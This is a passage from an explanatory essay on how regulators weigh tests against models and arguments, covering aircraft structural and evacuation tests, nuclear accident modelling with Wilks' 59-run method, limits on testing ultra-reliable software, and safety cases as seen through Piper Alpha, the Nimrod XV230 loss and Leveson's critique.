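This margin covers scatter in the tests but not the chance that the model is wrong about a modified seat, so the FAA restricts the modifications. A company should not use tests of a four-legged seat to validate a model of a three-legged one, or a forward crash test to validate a model of a vertical impact. Significant changes to how the seat transfers load to the floor require new tests.

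The FAA also refuses to accept a model validated against another validated model. Otherwise, errors could accumulate from one model to the next. If the first of three models gave loads 10% below those measured on a real seat, and each later model gave loads 10% below those of the one before it, the third would be 27% too low, even though every comparison had met the 10% target.

The circular warns that if nothing broke or permanently bent in the validation tests, they provide little confidence that the model can predict failure, and this applies well beyond seats.

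Seat makers were slow to adopt the procedure, at least in one region. In *Los Angeles ACO Experience*, Farina (2012) reported from an FAA certification office that two seat companies had "tested the waters" in the previous two years, hoping to shorten development and run fewer costly tests.

### The A380 wing

On February 14, 2006, Airbus was bending the wings of an A380 test airframe in Toulouse towards ultimate load. The wings had already carried limit load. Both cracked at the same moment, between the engines, when the tips were more than 24 feet above their resting position, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006). FlightGlobal's *Airbus to reinforce part of A380 wing after March static test rupture* put the load at 1.45 times limit load, about 3% short of the required 1.5.

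This was an excellent prediction by the usual standards of validation, but the design had so little strength to spare that it still failed the test. AIN suggested that earlier efforts to save weight might have left no margin for error. A company that uses a model to decide where to remove metal will tend to remove it where the model predicts spare strength, including places where the model overestimates it. The finished design may therefore be weakest where the overestimate is largest.

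The following month Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company EADS, told reporters that "the static test of the wing will not be redone", as FlightGlobal reported. Airbus instead analysed the rupture and strengthened the wing by adding strips to some of the stringers, the long members that stiffen the wing's skin. A Flight International report copied into the forum thread *A380 modification because of the test results* gave the extra weight as 30 kg for aircraft already built. For later aircraft, Airbus planned to machine the extra strength into the parts themselves. Kingsley-Jones, also writing for Flight International, quoted Airbus's head of A380 wing engineering as saying that EASA had reviewed the findings and approved the approach, but had not yet approved the interim modifications.

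That use of analysis was defensible because a test had shown where a real wing would break, and the wing had carried nearly the whole load. The calculation had to cover only the last 3% and the effect of the added strips. Under the FAA's 2014 guidance, the need for further tests after an early failure likewise depends on how well the company understands the failure and whether the test can validate the analysis.

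### The 787's wing-body join

Boeing had a larger problem with the 787, whose wings are made mostly of composite, layers of fibre bonded with resin. According to FlightGlobal's timeline, strain gauges on the test airframe gave readings in late May 2009 that did not match the model, and the upper part of the join between wing and fuselage was damaged. The layers had separated at the ends of 17 stringers on each wing.

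Engineers told The Spokesman-Review that the damage happened just beyond limit load, which is about two-thirds of the load the wing had to carry without failing. The exact figure is uncertain, partly because FlightGlobal reported that Boeing loaded the wings to 120–130% of limit load in April, a month before the damage came to light. The 787's join clearly fell much further short of the requirement than the A380's wing did, although the two shortfalls are not strictly comparable because the 787's wing had local damage and the A380's ruptured.

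Boeing first responded with another analysis, which indicated that the aircraft could fly that month as planned. After more testing, the company postponed the flight on June 23 (Boeing, 2009). Scott Carson, who ran Boeing's airliner business, explained that detailed analysis had narrowed the range of safe flight conditions so much that a test flight would not have been useful.

One of Boeing's managers told reporters that the area at fault measured a few square inches. Aerospace Testing International's retrospective reports that Boeing blamed manufacturing while insiders blamed the design. The fix seems to fit the insiders' account better, because it changed the shape of the parts. Engineers cut a U-shaped notch into the end of each stringer to move load into the titanium fittings, and installed new reinforcements at all 34 places.

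The modified airframe had to pass a repeat of the limit-load test before the first flight, and Boeing (2009) announced on December 10 that it had. By the end of March 2010, the airframe had also been through the ultimate-load test, at 150% of limit load, with its wings flexed upwards by about 25 feet, according to Boeing's account of the programme. More physical evidence made sense here than for the A380, because Boeing's model had been wrong about how load passed through the join, and a corrected version of the same model was weak evidence that the repair would work.

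Both companies ran these tests themselves, so internal evidence exposed both errors. An outside tester was not what made the difference. What mattered was that the rules required a kind of evidence that could contradict the company's model, and a cracked wing is hard to interpret away. (The role of company staff who approve designs for the regulator, which came under scrutiny after the 737 MAX crashes, is a separate matter.)

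### Ninety seconds to leave the aircraft

People's behavior in an evacuation is harder to model than the behavior of a wing. Under section 25.803 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the manufacturer of an aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats must show that everyone on a full aircraft, including the crew, can reach the ground within 90 seconds in simulated emergency conditions. This requires an actual demonstration unless the FAA's Administrator finds that analysis combined with testing will provide equivalent data, so analysis alone is not enough. *Appendix J to Part 25* requires the demonstration to take place in near-darkness, with outside light of no more than 0.3 foot-candles.

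The FAA introduced the 90-second evacuation demonstration for manufacturers in 1967, as it recounts in *Airworthiness standards*. An industry working group later helped with the guidance but could not agree on when analysis should replace the demonstration, so the FAA decided that itself.

A simple calculation shows why they might have disagreed. Suppose 180 people leave through four exits, each exit takes 12 seconds to open, and one person per second then goes down each slide. If the passengers divide evenly, 45 use each exit and the last person is out after 57 seconds. If 80 of them head for the same exit, the last person is out after 92 seconds and the aircraft fails. Separate tests could measure the opening time and the flow down a slide very accurately, but they would not show how passengers divide among the exits.

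The full demonstration also has faults. Volunteers can get hurt, and protecting them makes the test less realistic. Airbus assessed its volunteers' agility before the A380 demonstration, the first time anyone had done so. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 seconds* calls this a reasonable precaution but says it does not reflect normal airline operations. A single successful run is also weak evidence that the next would succeed, because an aircraft whose evacuation times were spread evenly around 90 seconds would pass about half the time.

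Combining partial tests with analysis is reasonable for a new version of an aircraft with the same type and arrangement of exits, if an earlier demonstration has already shown how people move through that cabin. Authorities have sometimes given credit for earlier tests in this way. The approach is less convincing for an unfamiliar cabin layout.

### The case for more analysis

Supporters of wider "certification by analysis" want simulation to replace more physical tests. EASA finds the name slightly confusing because it suggests that testing would disappear. In its 2020 draft, EASA accepts the usual arguments about cost and the range of conditions a model can cover, and acknowledges that wider use of models could make aircraft safer. Its main worry is that modern software is "deceivingly simple to use", so an inexperienced analyst can easily produce a convincing wrong answer.

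Flight tests can also kill people. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed in Roswell, New Mexico, during a take-off test with one engine throttled back to imitate a failure, killing all four people on board. US accident investigators found that Gulfstream had overestimated how far the wing could tilt near the ground before it stalled. A simulator would have put nobody at risk, but with the same estimate it would have shown a safe take-off. Simulation is still the better place to begin, provided that engineers then approach the real limit in small steps and stop when the aircraft behaves differently from the model.

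Helicopter makers also want to avoid dangerous flight tests, such as engine failures close to the ground. *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) describes how they could use flight simulation to support certification. The process includes judging the simulation's influence on the decision, its predictability and its credibility, which resembles V&V 40's approach for medical devices.

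Formal acceptance has moved slowly. The standards body SAE International issued its *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025) in February of that year, but it does not cover structures. The FAA (2024) reissued its seat circular in November with minor changes. The wording of the evacuation rule had not changed by February 2026, and the demonstration remained the default. EASA proposed a memorandum on structural models in July 2020, but the agency's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* showed that it was still reviewing comments in December 2025. Manufacturers can meanwhile keep using the mix of tests and analysis that EASA already accepts, but the agency advises any company that wants to drop a customary test to seek agreement early.

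## Nuclear accident models, safety margins and the regulator's own checks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, relies on computer models to predict whether the fuel would survive accidents such as a break in the largest pipe. Nobody can test this by breaking the pipe in each new nuclear power station, whereas Airbus could bend an A380 wing until it cracked. The company applying for the reactor licence normally supplies the calculations.

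Loss-of-coolant accidents shaped these rules. In a typical reactor, water carries heat away from thousands of thin metal tubes, called cladding, that are filled with uranium fuel. If a large pipe breaks, much of the water escapes within seconds. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with about 6% of the reactor's full power, or some 200 megawatts in a large plant. An emergency system has to get water back to the tubes before they overheat.

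The governing rule is 10 CFR 50.46, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems* (eCFR). The calculated temperature of the cladding must not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and oxidation must not consume more than 17% of its thickness at any point. The rule also limits how much hydrogen the hot metal and steam may produce. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue over the long term. According to *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (2026), the temperature and oxidation limits were developed as stand-ins for that coolable shape. Cladding that oxidizes at high temperature becomes brittle, and if it shatters, fuel could collect where water cannot reach it.

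The regulator therefore sets the pass mark, as in a prescribed test, but the applicant calculates the result. The applicant must model enough breaks, of different sizes and in different places, to be confident that it has included the worst.

### Pessimistic and realistic models

From 1974, the NRC prescribed much of the calculation as well. Appendix K of its rules requires modellers to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its permitted power, and that decay heat is 20% higher than the standard values of the time. The eCFR text also requires them to assume that there is always enough steam to react with the metal around a rupture. If the calculated temperature stays below the limit under these assumptions, the temperature should stay below it in a real accident too, though the calculation doesn't show by how much.

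Since 1988, companies have also been allowed to use a realistic model and state its uncertainty. They must show that the model describes the reactor's behaviour realistically, compare it with experiments and estimate the uncertainty in both the method and the inputs. They must then show a high probability of staying within the limits. NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) accepts 95%. It also calls for models that predict the average of the experimental data rather than the pessimistic extreme.

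In an invented example, the Appendix K calculation for a plant gives 2,150°F, while a realistic model gives 1,600°F with a 95% bound of 1,850°F. With the realistic model, the company has 350 degrees to spare instead of 50, and might ask to run the reactor at higher power. NRC staff judged the extra risk from a 5% increase in power to be negligible.

The NRC gave its reasons in the notice announcing the change (Federal Register, 1988). Research since 1974 had confirmed that real temperatures would be much lower than Appendix K predicted. The old method was needlessly restricting some reactors, which made electricity more expensive. It could also lead to worse emergency equipment and procedures. Engineers may prepare badly for a realistic accident if they design for one that could not happen.

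One critic replied that the only reason for the change was to save money and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC answered that large margins had made sense in 1974, when engineers understood these accidents poorly, and that margins could shrink as uncertainty did. That is right in principle, but it holds only if the remaining uncertainty has been fully estimated. The margin in a realistic model mostly covers uncertainties that analysts have identified, so it offers less protection than a pessimistic model against mistakes nobody has thought of.

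Appendix K itself contained such a mistake. It listed a heat transfer formula, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, as acceptable, but the formula later turned out to overstate cooling under some conditions. In 1988 the NRC took it off the list but let companies keep it in models it had already approved, because comparisons with the NRC's own codes showed that those models were still very pessimistic overall. A company would lose this permission if it changed its model in a way that cut the calculated temperature by 50°F or more. In a realistic model, the same error would have used up much more of the margin.

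One of the commissioners, James Asselstine, had asked whether the new rule should require a fixed extra margin on top of the realistic calculation. The NRC decided against it because the aim was realism and applicants already had to account for uncertainty. (Bank regulators later chose differently when they put floors under the capital requirements that banks' models produce.)

### Why 59 runs are enough

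A single run of an accident model gives one peak temperature for one set of inputs, but many of the inputs are uncertain. In *Comparisons of Wilks' and Monte Carlo Methods* (2016), Zhang, Szilard and colleagues varied 11 of them for a large reactor, including its power, the temperature of the emergency water and how well heat passes through a film of steam. Mapping every possible result could require thousands of runs, which for years took too much computing time. The industry instead adopted a formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks had published in 1941 for manufacturing.

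Call T the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows T, but a run with randomly drawn inputs has a 0.95 chance of coming out below it. The chance that n independent runs all come out below T is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one comes out above it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. When that happens, the highest result is a safe upper bound on T. For 95% confidence, the company needs

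1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The company runs the model 59 times and compares the highest temperature with 2,200°F. Fifty-nine is the smallest number of runs that gives at least 95% confidence that the highest result covers 95% of possible results (58 runs give 94.9%, and 59 give 95.2%). Engineers call this a one-sided 95/95 bound. The method became so popular because the number of runs does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain or how the results are distributed.

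Zhang and colleagues put the minimum at 93 runs if the company must bound two results at once, such as temperature and oxidation. A company that needs only one bound can also make 93 runs and use the second-highest result, since the chance that at least two of the 93 results exceed T is just over 95%.

The highest of 59 runs is usually a cautious figure. Half the time it is above the temperature that 98.8% of runs would stay below, and Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that it tends to overpredict substantially. But it depends on which 59 runs are drawn. Zhang and colleagues prefer many more runs, now that computing is cheaper, and made 1,023 at each of three points in the fuel's life. At one of those points, several runs exceeded a temperature limit that the NRC was then considering. If five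 of the 1,023 exceeded it, a random 59 would include none of the five about three-quarters of the time. The 95% standard tolerates a small share of bad results, so this would not count as a failure, but engineers would want to know what those five runs had in common.

Luck also makes selective reporting possible. A company that made five sets of 59 runs and submitted the set with the lowest maximum would have about a 22% chance of submitting a bound that was too low, instead of 5%. The company can prevent this by recording the number of runs and the starting point of its random-number generator before it begins.

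### What the runs leave out

Wilks' formula covers only the inputs that the company varies, within the ranges it chose. Zhang and colleagues varied heat transfer through the steam film from 0.7 to 1.3 times its standard value. If the true figure were 0.6, more runs would not reveal it. More runs also would not reveal a missing mechanism or a wrong equation, because all 59 use the same model. If such an error made every run 200 degrees too cool, the bound would be 200 degrees too low. The 95% confidence therefore applies only to what the model would predict, and only experiments can show how well those predictions match a reactor.

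The limits can be wrong too. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits after research found additional ways for cladding to become brittle. Zhang and colleagues explain that the new limits would have depended on how much hydrogen the cladding had absorbed before the accident, and that the existing limits might not be cautious enough for heavily used fuel. The rule on eCFR still had the old limits in July 2026. The 2026 review describes an industry effort to leave fuel in reactors for longer, which raises the question of whether the fuel would break up and scatter during an accident. Aviation regulators try to restrict this kind of extrapolation.

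Companies must also report errors they find in their models after approval. They have 30 days to report a significant error, meaning one that changes the calculated temperature by more than 50°F, and they list smaller ones in an annual report. Some companies wanted to report only the errors that had made their results too optimistic. The NRC refused, because a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model. It also refused to let errors offset each other. If one correction raises the temperature by 30°F and another lowers it by 28°F, the net change is only 2°F, but the company must add the sizes of the two changes, which gives 58°F, and report within 30 days. This is a good rule because errors can cancel by chance, as in the insulin example.

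### Accidents on a small scale

The models are checked against reality mostly through experiments in facilities much smaller than a power station. Some experiments isolate one process, such as steam escaping through a crack. Others, called integral tests, reproduce a whole accident with pipes, pumps and a core. Under the 1989 guidance, companies should compare their computer codes with both kinds of experiment, at several sizes.

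The best-known integral facility was LOFT, the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor in Idaho. It produced 50 megawatts of heat, about a seventieth as much as the plant that Zhang and colleagues modelled. From 1978, researchers ran it on nuclear fuel, opened valves to imitate a broken pipe and recorded what happened to the cladding. Most integral tests instead use electrically heated rods, which cannot show how real fuel behaves, a limitation that the NRC's guidance treats as a separate source of uncertainty.

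In the first of these tests, water returned to the core within seconds and cooled the cladding earlier than the codes had predicted. The error was on the safe side, but researchers still had to work out whether a full-size reactor would behave the same way, or whether the thermometers attached to the outside of the cladding had helped to cool it.

A small facility also cannot be an exact scale model, because gravity stays the same. Designers often keep the full height and make everything narrower. A pipe that is a tenth as wide but just as tall holds a hundredth of the water and has a tenth of the wall area, so each litre of water touches ten times as much hot metal. A code may therefore match the small facility for reasons that do not apply to the large one. Under the guidance, a code that cannot be scaled up is unacceptable if its predictions are too optimistic.

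An international programme called BEMUSE tested how well specialists could handle this step. Teams from several countries first calculated a LOFT test, where they could compare their results with measurements. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for a Nuclear Power Plant*, by Reventos, Glaeser and colleagues, describes the next exercise, in which the teams applied their methods to a simulated accident at a full-size plant. No measurements exist for that accident, so the teams could only compare their answers with each other's. The programme also found that results depended on the skill of the people using the code.

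Full-size experiments are possible for parts of an accident. One worry was that steam escaping through the broken pipe would carry the emergency water out before it reached the core. A critic of the 1988 rule objected that full-scale data on this were not yet available. The NRC replied that one full-scale test had shown more margin than small-scale tests had suggested, and that companies would have to account for the remaining uncertainty anyway. It went ahead with the rule without waiting for the other tests.

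### The regulator's own calculations

The NRC can question a company's model in detail because it has its own accident codes, including TRAC and RELAP5. In 1988 it wrote that twenty years of experience had shown that independent analysis with independent methods was the most effective way to review a new model. It had developed its own method for estimating uncertainty partly to audit applications. In an independent check, called confirmatory analysis, the agency's staff or contractors build a separate model of the plant and simulate the same accident. If their results differ from the applicant's, they ask the applicant to explain why.

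Agreement between two codes is weaker evidence if they share equations or were tuned to the same experiments. The NRC lets applicants use its codes, so its own check could repeat an applicant's mistake. But it requires applicants to show that the code suits their particular plant and to work out the uncertainty themselves.

The regulator went much further in its review of the AP600, a reactor that Westinghouse submitted for approval in 1992. Most reactors use pumps to deliver emergency water, but the AP600 uses gravity and natural circulation. A tank ten metres above the core supplies only about one atmosphere of pressure, while the reactor normally operates at around 150. The reactor must therefore release pressure before the water can flow in, and a small error in the predicted pressure could lead to a wrong prediction of whether the water arrives on time. Experiments on pumped systems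 provided little evidence about this process.

Westinghouse tested scaled versions of the system in Italy and at Oregon State University. The NRC also paid for its own tests at ROSA, a Japanese facility that it had adapted to resemble the AP600 at full height and about a thirtieth of the volume. It ran more tests at Oregon State, some with more equipment failures than Westinghouse had to assume for its licence, and compared the measurements with RELAP5 calculations. The NRC certified the design in December 1999.

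This was expensive, but it gave the agency measurements that Westinghouse did not control, including for some accidents that the agency chose itself. Rerunning Westinghouse's model could not have provided these. Nobody ever built an AP600, so its operation has never provided a further check.

A regulator with its own experts can still be slow to accept criticism of its methods. Mark Leyse, a member of the public, petitioned the NRC to tighten its rules, arguing that experiments on bundles of fuel rods showed the rules were not cautious enough. The agency opened a docket in 2009 and rejected his two petitions in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature* (2021).

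### Reactors that another agency has approved

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to create a faster route for reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly Defense) had already tested. ANS's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026) explains that these departments can authorize demonstration and military reactors without an NRC licence. The order also required the NRC to focus on new risks and not revisit those that either department had already addressed. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the NRC published its final rule on October 26, 2026, and the rule took effect on November 25.

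Before this change, a company with an innovative design could support each safety feature with analysis, tests or experience, including enough data to check its models over normal operation and specified accidents. Alternatively, it could test a prototype over the same range of conditions. The NRC (2026) first proposed to add a department's authorization and successful testing as a third option. The final rule put this option in a separate paragraph and required applicants to explain how the earlier authorization satisfies NRC regulations, including the existing requirements for tests and analysis. Applicants must also address any changes in the design, the site, the hazards or the assumptions behind the earlier approval.

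Jeremy Bowen, who runs the NRC's Office of Advanced Reactors, said in an NRC announcement (2026), "We're going to build on that work, not repeat it." Measurements from a working reactor are often better evidence than a model of one, and paying to repeat the same experiment does not improve safety. The agency expects savings for itself and for applicants but could not quantify them.

Beyond Nuclear (2026), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, opposed the proposal together with 12 other organizations. They argued that the NRC could accept another agency's safety findings without verifying them, and that the proposal did not define what counts as having shown that a design can "function safely". They also objected that the Energy Department promotes nuclear power. Congress separated promotion from regulation in the 1970s, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done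 both. The NRC received 136 comments, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), and responded by clarifying that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement.

The critics have a stronger case against adopting the department's conclusions than against using its data. The developer may have built the reactor and taken the measurements, and the department's approval does not turn them into an external test. The value of the data also depends on what the reactor did during testing. If a serious accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a year, a year without one is 99.9% likely and reveals almost nothing about that accident. As with the aircraft seats in which nothing broke, a smooth run is poor evidence for a model of failure. Tests that deliberately cut the cooling or shut off the pumps would provide much better evidence.

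Guidance that took effect on November 23 is optional for applicants and covers only selected areas of the requirements, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026). An earlier document may do more to improve the evidence. Camacho's *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (2026) reports that it allows NRC staff to observe DOE and Pentagon safety reviews, ask questions and submit comments. Staff could then point out a missing measurement while the test reactor is still available to make it.

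## Safety cases and the use of argument where tests cannot settle the matter

Some failures are too rare to test for, even when the finished product is available in a laboratory. The arithmetic is the same as for the 59 runs of a reactor model, but here it gives a limit on the failure rate. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the value that gives such a run only a 5% chance:

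(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

The rule of three implies that if an emergency shutdown system works in all of 3,000 realistic trials, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. Many companies can afford a test like that.

The usual target for critical systems on airliners is far stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the target would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems. By the rule of three, a company would need three billion hours without a failure to show that its system had met the target. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 340 years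 with a thousand copies running at once.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought companies could rarely afford to test more than ten.

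Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how much confidence a test without failures justifies. Someone who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should expect only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Someone who starts with strong confidence in the program can justify a much better forecast, but most of that confidence comes from somewhere other than the test.

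### Why there is no easy shortcut

One way to avoid the wait is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini tried this on test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

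Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the failures were independent. Even a test that finds no shared failures can't show that they are rare enough, because if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting a century has a more than 90% chance of finding none.

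A developer's past successes give only limited assurance about its next project. If all n of its projects have succeeded and nothing else is known, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company with eight successes in eight projects, that is 90%, and the estimate applies only if the ninth project resembles the others.

Aircraft engineers can test a wing at 150% of the load they expect in service, but software has no comparable measure of stress. An unusual combination of events makes it fail. Mathematical proof can rule out some errors, and engineers have proved small operating systems correct against their specifications. But the proof covers only a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

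Combining these kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any of them alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expected the gain to fall well short of what was needed. The committee behind IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the committee also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Regulators can either loosen the target or stop expecting a test to prove that a system meets it. If they keep the strict target, someone has to argue from the design, the tests and past experience that the system is safe enough, and a safety case sets out that argument so that other people can challenge it.

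### The parts of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, traces their formal introduction to UK nuclear regulation in 1965. Early safety cases were mostly prose. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard developed diagrams to show how the parts of a safety case fit together, building on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on everyday argument. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, describes Adelard's approach, which supports claims about a system with arguments and evidence.

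Suppose a company makes bakery ovens that burn gas, with a controller that must close the gas valve if the flame goes out. The company's safety case might contain the following:

- **Claim:** In bakeries that service the oven yearly, the controller will miss no more than one flame failure in 1,000.
- **Evidence:** Engineers put out the flame 3,000 times on a test rig, and the valve closed every time.
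- **Argument:** By the rule of three, the failure rate on the rig is below one in 1,000, and flames go out on the rig in much the same ways as in bakeries.
- **Assumptions:** The company sells ovens with the same software as the one on the rig, and bakeries carry out the yearly service.

The arithmetic is the strongest part of this case, and the comparison between the rig and a bakery is the weakest. Running the same test another 3,000 times would not improve that comparison.

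A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could be wrong. Some contradict the claim, such as a report from a bakery where the gas stayed on. Others cast doubt on the evidence. The engineers may have changed the software after the test, or the rig may have recorded the command to close the valve without checking that the valve moved. A defeater can also be a reason that sound evidence may not support the claim. The rig was clean, for example, but in a bakery, flour on the flame sensor might prevent it from detecting that the flame had gone out.

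If the company repeats the test 100 times with floury sensors and the controller misses two flame failures, the claim is false as written. The company could redesign the sensor, or it could restrict the claim to bakeries that clean the sensor every week. The restriction costs almost nothing, but safety then depends on whether bakers keep up the cleaning in a busy week. A reviewer should be wary of such changes because they can make the argument sounder without making the oven any safer.

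### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

In July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, restarted a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. Escaping gas exploded, and the disaster killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990.

*Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) lists Piper Alpha among several accidents that prompted industries, including offshore, to reconsider their existing safety rules. Companies already had standards, often prescriptive codes, and could claim to be safe by satisfying them. In Kelly's view, they had failed to examine safety systematically and explain that examination to a regulator.

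Cullen recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations followed in 1992. By then, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, had taken over responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production.

Peter Wilkinson worked on the new regime at the HSE and later became a consultant, so he has a stake in its reputation. He writes in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that rules alone could not keep up with changes in technology, and that even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. Cullen therefore wanted goals as well as rules. The regulations fix some of the contents of a safety case, while the operator chooses the arguments and the regulator scrutinises them. One of the goals in UK safety law is to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and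 what counts as reasonably practicable is open to argument.

The change made the regulator's job harder, because judging whether a crew could survive a fire takes far more expertise than counting fire pumps.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and Safety Cases*). Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

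The aircraft had a duct that carried hot air between engines so that the crew could shut them down and restart them in flight. According to SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, the duct ran close to fuel pipes. The inquiry's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design changes. Engineers fitted the duct in about 1969, extended it to a cooling unit in about 1979, and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the hot duct. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

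The Nimrod already had a safety case, which was supposed to find and deal with hazards like this one. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases from 2001. A project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) completed the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

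BAE Systems listed the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73 but did not properly assess it. It left 40% of all the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The MOD team then had to judge the outstanding risks itself, and rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said the chance of such an explosion had been graded "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

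Several people were supposed to catch this mistake. The MOD team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, did not read BAE's reports carefully and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. 40% of the hazards were still open, which a reviewer could have questioned without being an expert on fuel systems.

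Haddon-Cave mainly blamed this carelessness on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He called the safety case an "archaeological" exercise, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The people preparing it collected old design documents when they should have carried out a fresh analysis.

The 30 years of flying were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Aircraft without permanent refuelling equipment had done much of it, and the fleet later flew heavily in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, so the early record was a poor guide to how often fuel would reach the duct in 2006. More recently, in November 2004, a duct on another Nimrod had ruptured before the safety case was finished. Haddon-Cave said this should have been a "wake up call".

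He also blamed cuts and constant reorganisation at the MOD, where the logistics organisation was trying to reduce costs by 20% in five years. *XV230 Chapter 13*, from the full report, links this pressure to management's failure to pay close attention to safety. The Nimrod's replacement was years late, and without the delays XV230 would probably have left service before the accident.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted the MOD to write shorter and more relevant ones in-house, under a new and independent airworthiness authority, and to call them "Risk Cases". The MOD later rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. The new name might have encouraged authors to look for danger, but it would not have made anyone read the reports. *MASSC Issue 3*, guidance from the new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, includes a chapter on common pitfalls that draws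 on the Nimrod case.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who helped test the 27 programs, sees a more basic problem in confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't, and even honest authors can do this. On this view, the Nimrod's safety case went wrong partly because its authors were asked to show that the aircraft was safe.

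The disagreement is partly over definitions. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, uses "safety case" to mean only an argument that a system is safe, which makes it one-sided by definition. Defenders use the term more broadly. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) says a good case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. That answers the objection in principle but does not show that people who write safety cases look very hard for such reasons in practice. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

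Leveson would require companies to follow a specific process. She argued in *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion (Leveson, 2014), that this avoids confirmation bias because nobody has to select what to tell the regulator. A mandatory hazard analysis does make it harder to leave out bad news, but people following the process still have to judge matters such as whether an explosion is "improbable", and they can skip steps. The MOD team had a safety management plan and did not follow it.

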